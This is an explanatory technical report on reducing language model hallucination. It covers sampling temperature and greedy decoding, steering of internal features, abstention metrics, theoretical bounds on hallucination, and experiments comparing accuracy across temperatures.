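# Reducing language model hallucination: sampling temperature and intervention on internal features

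## What hallucination, temperature and internal features are

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, explains that its output can be fluent, confident and wrong because the model produces plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. Such output is usually called hallucination, meaning a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or that the model's source does not support. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers. It gave three different titles, all of them wrong.

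Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Setting it to zero, so that the answer doesn't change from run to run, is a common remedy for hallucination. Another remedy is to find internal features, which track such things as whether a name is familiar, and change them while the model writes. Either remedy could make the answer true, but it could also make the model decline to answer or give the same wrong answer every time.

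### From a question to a token

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is the token's hidden state, or activation. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in it. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so the state at the end of the question can contain information about "band", "first gig" and "Boardwalk". A feed-forward network then transforms each token's state separately.

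From the hidden state at the final position, the last step computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Typical values of T run from 0 to 2, according to Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*. To see what T does, pretend that the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with invented logits of 3 for "Oasis", 2 for "Blur" and 1 for "Pulp":

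| Temperature | Oasis | Blur | Pulp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j)/T). If z_i is larger than z_j, even slightly, this ratio grows without limit as T falls towards 0, so the top token's probability approaches 1. At exactly T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between tokens but never changes their order. If the logits of "Oasis" and "Blur" were swapped, a low enough temperature would make "Blur" all but certain.

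Two other settings often accompany temperature. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws from those. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so at T = 1 and p = 0.9 it would exclude "Pulp" in the table. Any procedure that turns token probabilities into text is called decoding. After picking a token, the model appends it to the input and runs again to predict the next one.

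One can intervene at two points in this loop without changing the question or the trained weights, either by editing the hidden states as they pass through the layers or by changing how the final choice is made from the logits. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, lists three further points of intervention: the evidence supplied in the prompt, the claims in a finished draft, and the decision whether to answer at all. A web search can supply a fact that the model lacks, but lowering the temperature or editing a hidden state adds no new evidence and can only change how the model uses what it learned in training.

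### Three failures under one name

How much that limit matters depends on why the model named the wrong band. It may have learned nothing usable about the Boardwalk gig in training, or it may have learned about the gig but failed to recall it when asked. Or the user may have pasted in an article about the gig, and the model ignored or contradicted it. People call all three cases hallucination, but the cases need different remedies.

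A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish the two cases. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question with that passage as context. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, using two phrasings in each of two directions ("Which band played first at the Boardwalk?" and "Where did Oasis play first?"). They drew eight responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct.

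Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they had to answer directly, and 11 to 12 percent even when they could reason at length first. The problem in small models was storage. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma3 failed to store 85 percent of the facts, compared with 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version.

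I would not read the recall figures as the share of ordinary questions these models get wrong. A model "knows" a fact in this scheme only if it answers all four questions correctly, so a single miss in the reverse direction counts as a failure. Wikipedia also covers relatively prominent facts, as the paper states, and storage is presumably worse for obscure ones. Still, the gap between storage and recall is large, so a remedy that adds no information could help to some extent.

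In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) drew the same distinction in three smaller open models, then tested a remedy on both kinds of error. They put each question to a model six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as having the fact if all six answers were correct and as lacking it if none were. When they then changed the prompt, the models answered wrongly in 4 to 24 percent of the cases where they had the fact. Even adding an instruction to be factual and a worked example could cause such errors. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but called it a pentagon under this "truthful" prompt.

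To reduce these errors, the team added a further request for factual answers before the prompt. This corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors on facts that the model had, depending on model, dataset and setting, and at most 3.2 percent of the errors on facts that it lacked. A method's average success can therefore depend more on the mix of questions than on the method. The study also left out every question that a model got right on some of its six tries and wrong on others. This makes it less relevant to temperature, because the sampling rule has the most room to change the answer on those questions.

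Errors about a supplied document differ because they are judged against that document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Asked for the location given in the passage, a model answers Paris. The answer is factually correct but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage.

Bang and colleagues call this kind intrinsic hallucination. They call output that is inconsistent with the training data extrinsic hallucination, and they treat truth about the world separately, as factuality. By their definitions, if a model's training data ends in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination.

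Not everyone divides the subject this way, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects to the rival division into faithfulness and factuality errors because it confuses the source of an error with how the error is judged. That paper's own account assumes that a model whose training data included Wikipedia should answer correctly on anything Wikipedia covers, which is hard to reconcile with the 85 percent storage failure in the smallest Gemma3. The definition of Bang and colleagues is also hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. *HalluLens* itself has to assume that the data includes Wikipedia.

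The broader definition given at the start, which counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, is easier to apply because a question without a document can be checked with only the correct answer. The rest of this report is mainly about facts that a model never learned and facts that it learned but did not produce. It discusses errors about documents only where an experiment uses documents.

### Features, probes and steering

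A hidden state of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, and any one of those numbers may mean nothing on its own. Researchers have found that some directions in this space correspond to recognisable properties of the text. The further a state lies along such a direction, the more strongly the property is present. Such a direction is called a feature. If v is a vector of length one in that direction, the dot product h·v measures how strongly the feature is present in the hidden state h.

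The simplest tool for finding an internal feature is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to labelled examples such as true and false statements. It is often a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Simhi and colleagues fitted linear probes to sort a model's answers into correct ones, errors from missing knowledge and errors despite knowledge. The probes performed well above chance, so hidden states carry some information about which kind of error the model is making. How far this generalises is in dispute. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point to several studies in which probes for truthfulness transferred poorly to new material, and they doubt that a single direction for truth exists across rare facts.

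With a probe, one must know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder lifts that restriction. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_m·d_m

The d's are the dictionary directions, b is a constant offset, and each f is the strength of one feature in this hidden state. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the hidden state has numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. Training doesn't give the directions meanings, so someone has to read the passages where a feature is active and propose a label, such as "this name is familiar". The label may fit loosely or cover only part of what the feature responds to. The reconstruction also leaves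 a remainder that no feature accounts for.

Probes and autoencoders only read hidden states. Steering changes them while the model generates text, most simply by adding a multiple of a feature's direction:

h' = h + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a suppresses the feature. The direction v may come from a probe or an autoencoder's dictionary, but often it is the difference between the average hidden states on two contrasting sets of prompts. The experimenter must also choose which layer and token positions to edit. Huang stresses that the same v can produce several different interventions depending on these choices. An edit at the last token of the question directly affects the first word of the answer, but it affects later words only through the steps that attend to that position.

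Steering can change which token has the highest logit, but temperature cannot. If the edit comes after the last layer, and we ignore the normalisation step that most models apply there, the logit of token i before steering is w_i·h, where w_i is that token's row in the output matrix. Steering adds a·(w_i·v) to this logit. The amount differs between tokens, so the second-ranked token can move into first place. The effects of an edit at an earlier layer are harder to predict, because every later layer reprocesses the altered state.

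A feature that predicts errors need not cause them, and overlooking this is the main pitfall in this area. A direction might separate true from false statements only because the false ones in the sample were worded differently. Huang therefore asks for matched statements with the labels reversed, for paraphrases, and for edits of the same size in random directions. If random edits reduce false answers just as much, the reduction can't be attributed to the named feature.

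### Counting errors and refusals

Suppose that an intervention does bring the number of false answers down. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the model did with the questions it used to get wrong, and a single "hallucination rate" conceals that. A model that declines to answer, or replies that it does not know, abstains. Coverage, C, is the share of questions that it answers. Conditional error, R, is the share of wrong answers among the questions answered. Multiplying them gives the joint error, C·R, the share of all submitted questions that end in a wrong answer. Two imaginary models show how far these numbers can diverge over 100 questions:

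| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 6 |
| Right | 70 | 54 |
| Coverage C | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Conditional error R | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Joint error C·R | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Y looks better on both error measures, and its joint error is a fifth of X's, but it gives 54 right answers where X gives 70. If Y is X with an added rule for declining, the rule has removed 24 wrong answers and 16 right ones. That may be a good trade in a hospital but a poor one where wrong answers do little harm.

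Joint error can also fall when a model is no more accurate on the questions it answers. Suppose X declines 40 of its 100 questions at random. On average, its joint error drops from 0.30 to 0.18, its conditional error stays at 0.30, and its right answers fall to 42. A change that only makes X repeat the same 30 mistakes on every run leaves all the figures in its column unchanged.

Real models differ in much the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of short factual questions whose answers are graded as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". OpenAI later reported that o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, got 24 percent of them right and 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent.

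The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, and by that measure the newer model cut hallucination by almost two thirds. The conditional error, calculated from the same figures, fell less, from about 76 to about 54 percent, so the newer model was still wrong more often than right when it answered. It also gave slightly fewer right answers overall, so a ranking that counted only right answers would have put o4-mini ahead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this kind of scoring rewards unwarranted guessing.

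Hedged answers also make hallucinations harder to count. Yona and colleagues use "hallucination" only for confident errors, so "possibly Blur, but I am not sure" would not count as one. Two graders will report different rates for the same model if one marks such answers wrong and the other marks them as abstentions.

How well a model can abstain depends on its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Calibration alone is not enough for abstention. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 60 percent of the answers it gives with 60 percent confidence are right. A model that gave every answer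 60 percent confidence and was right 60 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, as Yona and colleagues point out, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got a quarter of its answers wrong. Reducing its error rate to 5 percent by abstention meant discarding 52 percent of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28 percent, and it became negligible only at about 0.95 and above.

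## What temperature zero can change in theory

Unlike abstention, which reduces wrong answers by withholding some of them, setting the temperature to zero only makes the model choose its top-ranked token at every step (greedy decoding). The ranking itself doesn't change, so the effect at each step depends on whether the top token is right. Greedy decoding removes the risk of sampling a worse token when the top one is right, but it also removes the chance of sampling the right token when the top one is wrong.

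### Answers of one token

An invented example shows how the two effects can add up. Suppose a model is given 100 questions with one-token answers. On 70 of them, the right token is the most likely, with probability 0.8. On the other 30, a wrong token is the most likely, and the right one has probability 0.1. Sampling at T = 1 gets 70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.1 = 59 answers right on average, and greedy decoding gets 70.

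| | Sampling at T = 1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Right, among the 70 with the right token on top | 56 | 70 |
| Right, among the 30 with a wrong token on top | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong in total | 41 | 30 |

Greedy decoding corrects 14 answers that sampling got wrong by chance and loses 3 that it got right by chance, for a net gain of 11. The 30 remaining errors now recur on every run. Under sampling, someone who asked one of these questions several times might have seen conflicting answers and become suspicious, but greedy decoding removes that warning by giving the same wrong answer each time.

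Most of the improvement comes before the temperature reaches zero. If each question has only two candidate answers, and the wrong token has a probability of 0.9 on the 30 hard questions, the model gets 54 answers right on average at T = 2, 59 at T = 1 and 66 at T = 0.5, and its average can't exceed 70 at any temperature.

Let G be the share of questions on which the right token is the most probable, and let M be the average probability that the model gives to the right token. Greedy decoding gets a share G of the questions right, and sampling at T = 1 gets a share M right on average, so greedy decoding helps when G exceeds M. But G can also be lower than M. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the right token is the most probable on 40, with a probability of 0.5, and the second most probable on the other 60, with a probability of 0.4. Sampling then gets 44 right on average, while greedy decoding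 gets 40.

Greedy decoding can't do worse than sampling if the model is calibrated, meaning that whenever it produces a given list of probabilities, a token with probability q is right in a share q of cases. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, q_max, so it is right with probability q_max. Sampling picks token i with probability q_i, and that token is right with probability q_i, so sampling is right with probability Σ q_i². This sum is at most q_max × Σ q_i = q_max. The model in the example where greedy decoding does worse therefore can't be calibrated. If its top token always had a probability of 0.5, for instance, that token was right only 40 percent of the time.

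Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much miscalibration greedy decoding can tolerate. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, derived sufficient conditions for it to be the best choice. Under one of them, greedy decoding is at least as accurate as sampling if the model's confidence in its top answer exceeds its confidence in sampled answers, on average, by enough to cover the calibration errors in both. The true probabilities are unknown, so Chen and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled questions to estimate whether the condition holds. If it fails, greedy decoding may still be best, but this is no longer guaranteed and the alternatives need testing. In their tests, sampling did better in only one case, with a model whose top answers were poorly calibrated.

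In practice, a model's most probable answer is sometimes wrong even when its certainty is high. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents such hallucinations on questions that the models can answer correctly. One of its measures rates certainty as higher when the meaning varies less across sampled answers. By this measure, even more of the hallucinations counted as certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, so part of the apparent certainty at low temperature comes from the sampling rule.

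### Answers of several tokens

Temperature preserves the probability ranking of tokens at each step, but it can change the ranking of whole answers. For example, with invented probabilities, the model might begin its answer to the earlier question about the first gig at the Boardwalk with "The" (0.6) or "Oasis" (0.4). After "The", it continues with "Verve" or "Charlatans", at 0.5 each. After "Oasis", it stops. "The Verve" and "The Charlatans" then have a probability of 0.30 each, and "Oasis" has 0.40.

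"Oasis" is the right answer and the most probable one, but greedy decoding never reaches it because it picks "The" at the first step, which leaves only two wrong bands to choose from. Sampling at T = 1 would have been right 40 percent of the time.

The problem appears at temperatures well above zero. At T = 0.5, the probability of "The" rises to 0.69 and that of "Oasis" falls to 0.31. Each of the two wrong bands then has a probability of about 0.35, higher than the right answer's. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers would instead mean squaring the three answer probabilities and rescaling them, which would raise "Oasis" to 0.47.

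*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) shows that sharpening whole answers multiplies each token's weight by a factor that ordinary temperature omits. The factor reflects how concentrated the probability is among the possible continuations after that token. In this example it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for "The" and 1 for "Oasis". Omitting the factor is harmless only if it is about the same for every candidate token.

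One could search directly for the most probable answer. Beam search keeps several partial answers at once and compares their total probabilities, so it would find "Oasis" here. But the most probable answer may not be true. On questions about charts, Chen and colleagues found beam search slightly less accurate than greedy decoding, with at most 81.4 percent accuracy compared with 83.1 percent.

The same mechanism can suppress an admission of ignorance. Suppose the model gives "Blur" a probability of 0.2 and splits the other 0.8 equally among eight refusals that each begin with a different token, such as "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". At T = 1, the model declines 80 percent of the time. Greedy decoding answers "Blur" every time, because each refusal's first token has a probability of only 0.1. If all eight refusals began with "I", that token would have a probability of 0.8 and the model would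 decline under greedy decoding.

### Why training leaves probability on false statements

So far we have treated the model's probabilities as fixed. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) explained why training should leave some probability on false statements even under ideal conditions.

They assumed an unchanging world in which every training document is true and contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary claim that can't be inferred from any rule. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They also assumed that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones, that nothing in the training data makes one unseen factoid more likely than another, and that the model writes without a prompt.

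The remaining condition is calibration, which Kalai and Vempala defined over meanings. Among the factoids that the model generates with probability z, the average probability in real text must also be z. Calibration over tokens would be too weak for their purpose, because trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated in that sense but mostly produce gibberish.

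Suppose that 20 percent of the lunch reports in the training data appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, a classical statistical result, implies that about 20 percent of future reports from the same source will not appear in the training data. About 20 percent of a calibrated model's output must therefore also be reports that are not in the training data. Nearly all possible reports of this kind are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so about 20 percent of its output is false.

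The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

H ≥ S − m − 3r/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε)/n)

H is the hallucination rate, and S is the number of factoids seen exactly once divided by n, the number of training documents. m is the miscalibration, and r is an upper limit on the ratio of true factoids to false ones. With a million documents, at most one true factoid per million false ones, and ε = 0.01, the last two terms are about 0.0003 and 0.006. If S = 0.20, a perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate at least 19 percent of the time.

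Kalai and Vempala also showed that the bound can't be much higher in general. They constructed a nearly calibrated model that generates known factoids most of the time and unseen ones at rate S, so it hallucinates at a rate of at most S.

The result is narrower than its title suggests, since it gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles, or facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala suspect that invented references have other causes, such as limited model capacity. They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since training after the first stage can reduce it, though the model becomes less calibrated.

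The bound depends heavily on the assumption that unseen factoids look alike, which includes that they are equally likely to be true and that they have equal expected probability of appearing in text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the second condition, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound becomes vacuous. Real data also contain patterns that a model could learn, such as a person eating the same lunch every day.

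In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extended the argument from arbitrary facts to errors in general. They linked generation to a hypothetical test of judging whether statements are valid. Half the test items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are drawn at random from a set of |E| plausible errors. A language model can be used to classify each statement as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise.

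This judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply false output. When it accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the item's weight in the test. When it rejects valid statements, the effect is less direct. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the real distribution does. Valid statements are few compared with errors, and below the threshold each can hold at most 1/|E|, so most of that probability must fall on errors. Adding the two effects gives

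error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is the difference between the model and the real distribution in the total probability above the threshold. Wherever nobody could tell true statements from false ones, as with birthdays absent from the training data, a model with small δ has to make errors.

The researchers expect δ to be small after the first stage of training. If δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant and rescaling would reduce the training loss, so a reasonably flexible model should learn to make that correction. OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after.

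The paper also extends the earlier bound to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". If a share s of the N training examples are questions that appear with an answer exactly once, then with 99 percent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays that number is 364. With s = 0.20, δ = 0 and N = 100 million, the bound is about 18 percent. With N = 10,000 the third term alone is 0.90, and the bound is empty.

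### What greedy decoding does to these bounds

Greedy decoding breaks the calibration assumption because it always produces the top answer, however low its probability. The miscalibration terms m and δ can then become large enough to make the theorems' lower bounds on errors negative, so the theorems no longer guarantee any errors.

Errors can remain at temperature zero. The OpenAI paper proves that a model that never errs on such facts must be miscalibrated, but a miscalibrated model can still err often. In the first example, greedy decoding gives 30 wrong answers with complete certainty.

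The model's top guess for a birthday it never saw in training is right on average one time in 365, the same as a random guess, because nothing in training favoured the true date. If 20 percent of the questions concern such birthdays and the model always answers, it will get almost all of them wrong at any temperature. It can avoid these errors only by declining to answer.

Whether greedy decoding makes the model decline can depend on something as trivial as the date format. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.05 and spreads the other 0.95 evenly over the 365 dates, about 0.0026 each. Sampling produces a made-up date 95 percent of the time, although "I don't know" is much more probable than any single date. If dates begin with the month, each month has a probability of about 0.08 at the first step, so greedy decoding selects a month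 and produces a false birthday. If dates begin with the day, most days have a probability of about 0.03, so the model declines every time. Temperature zero can therefore remove all the hallucinations in a group of such questions or make every answer a guess.

Another result in the paper has no calibration term, so it applies directly to greedy decoding. It concerns multiple-choice questions with one right answer, where the error rate depends on how well the type of model can represent the task. The researchers apply it to trigram models with two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", whose right continuations are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model sees only the last two words, which are the same in both prompts, so it must give both prompts the same answer or the same mixture of answers. It is therefore wrong at least half the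 time, with or without sampling.

Letter counting seems to show a similar limitation. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's open model, answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The company's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

### Why "I don't know" may rank low

If greedy decoding follows the ranking, training that pushes "I don't know" down the ranking matters a lot. The OpenAI paper argues that common tests reward such training. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't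 know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores zero. The expected score of answering with confidence p is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.5, guessing a birthday at random would lose almost a full point on average, so the model should decline.

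The proof that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing is simple and hard to dispute. The paper also claims that this incentive is why hallucinations persist after later training, but it supports that claim only with its survey of benchmarks and an analogy with students in exams, and with no training experiment. The 52 percent abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that developers can train against the incentive.

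Where the incentive to guess prevails, greedy decoding strengthens its effect. Suppose that after training, a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a guess and 0.4 to "I don't know". If it sampled from these probabilities, it would still answer "I don't know" in about four runs in ten, but under greedy decoding it would always guess. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

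### Hallucination and breadth

A model could avoid false statements by saying very little. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) give the extreme case of a model whose only output is "I am a language model". They study how much variety a model must give up to avoid falsehoods.

In their setting, K is the set of all true statements. The learner receives random samples from K, and its only other information is that K belongs to a given list of candidate sets, which may be infinite. A generator is consistent if the probability that all its possible outputs are true and outside the training data approaches 1 as the training data grow. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every true statement outside the training data also approaches 1. A generator that lacks breadth has mode collapse.

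Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already proved that consistency alone is possible for every countable list, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most such lists, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can have both consistency and breadth.

These definitions concern what a model can output at all, however rarely. At any temperature above zero, and without a cut-off such as top-k, softmax gives every token some probability, so the model can output any string, including false ones. Greedy decoding produces only one output per prompt, which gives up breadth. The theorem then no longer rules out consistency, but that output may still be false. The loss of variety matters little for a question with a single right answer and much more for a request for ten different stories.

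*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no notion of consistency with the rate of false outputs, and measures breadth as a density, roughly the share of true statements that the generator covers. It finds no fixed relationship between the two, so less variety does not automatically mean fewer falsehoods. For some collections of candidate sets, no amount of additional hallucination increases breadth. For others, the hallucination rate can't fall below a certain level even if breadth drops to zero. Collections of the second kind must be uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result covers every countable collection.

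Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a learner can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list if it sees examples of false statements as well as true ones. They suggest that human feedback after the first stage of training could supply the false examples.

Yona and colleagues cite the trade-off as proof that hallucination rates can't fall below a critical threshold without a drastic loss of diversity. This claim is stronger than the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, which a model could satisfy by giving a tiny probability to a single false statement. Yona and colleagues' own proposal, which doesn't depend on this reading, is that a model could answer and express how uncertain it is, instead of choosing between answering and declining. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that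 it might give a conflicting one. At temperature zero the model repeats its answer in either case, so checking whether its stated confidence is accurate requires samples at a higher temperature or the probabilities themselves.

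## Experiments that vary the temperature

In theory, a lower temperature can produce more wrong answers or fewer, depending on how often the model ranks the right token first. Researchers test this by asking the same model the same questions at several temperatures. In most of these experiments, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect, but high temperatures had a large effect.

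### The case for a low temperature

Two studies from 2024 support the usual advice to keep the temperature low. In *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) had models write the next reply in a conversation, using a passage of background knowledge. They trained a judge model to mark the replies that contained a hallucination. As the temperature rose, the share of marked replies stayed low and stable at first, then increased suddenly.

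The hallucination rate was stable at low temperatures before it increased, so going from a low temperature to zero would have done little to reduce it. The judge may have missed small changes, though, because it disagreed with the reference labels on about 14 percent of test samples, while the models hallucinated in only about 3 to 11 percent of replies at temperature 1. The experiment tested replies against a supplied passage, so it provides little evidence about facts that a model has to recall.

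Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, tested recall without giving the models a passage to draw on. They wrote 95 questions that each had a short list of well-known answers, then prompted models to list 25 answers. One prompt, for example, introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, wrote five lists per question at each temperature. As the temperature rose, its lists contained less repetition, but also more false facts and fewer true ones. The trend was the same for other models and for top-p sampling.

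The loss of true facts is expected because sampling sometimes misses a right answer that ranks first, but the rise in false facts is partly due to how they were counted. Ivgi and colleagues counted a false entry as a hallucination only when it first appeared in a list, and as a repetition after that. A list that repeats "purple" twenty times therefore has one hallucination, compared with twenty for a list of twenty different wrong colours. Greedy decoding scored better partly because it made the model repeat itself. The repetitive list is no more useful, but a reader will notice that something is wrong with it.

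### Small differences between 0 and 1

In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) found that temperature did not significantly change the accuracy of any of nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on multiple-choice problems. The models reasoned step by step and answered each of 100 questions ten times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The questions came from ten exams in subjects such as science, medicine, law and mathematics. With GPT-3.5 alone, Renze and Guven also tried five styles of prompt and a longer exam of 1,000 questions, and again found no significant change overall (p = 0.40).

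When the longer exam was split by subject, two of its ten parts did show a significant difference between temperatures. These were SAT mathematics and the analytical reasoning section of the American law-school admission test. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or wrong on all ten. At higher temperatures its results were more mixed, but its average accuracy stayed about the same.

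The study could have missed a small effect. The Kruskal-Wallis test it used treats the results at each temperature as if they came from different questions. Large differences in difficulty between questions can then hide a small difference between temperatures. Most of the models did lose a little accuracy as the temperature rose.

More recent evidence comes from Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, who measured hallucination directly. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming, each of which leads into a longer conversation. Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looks the source up. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support it. In programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions. Fan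 and colleagues tested two models at more than one temperature, GLM-4.7 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) in its reasoning mode and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent:

| Model and temperature | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, 0 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| GLM-4.7, 0.6 | 64.6 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 60.3 | 77.2 |
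| GLM-4.7, 1 | 69.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 1 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 25.2 | 59.6 |

Each model's average moved by only 0.4 points. Single subjects moved by up to 4.8 points, but in no consistent direction.

This is the most direct evidence on recent models, but it has two limitations. Outside programming, the rate is a share of the model's claims, so it does not measure whether the model made fewer claims at one temperature than at another. Another language model wrote the follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so only the opening questions were certain to be the same at every temperature.

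Fan and colleagues also cite a medical experiment in which six models read case descriptions that contained a made-up detail. On average, the models elaborated on the detail in 66 percent of cases. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered this to 44 percent, but setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

Greedy decoding has a small advantage in some tests. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* compares it with two sampling rules that discard improbable tokens and draw from the rest. On a test of hallucination about images, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles text and images, had a hallucination rate of 34 percent with greedy decoding and 35 and 38 percent with the sampling rules. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same model answered 73.2 percent of questions correctly with greedy decoding and 71.2 and 71.8 percent with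 the sampling rules at temperature 1.

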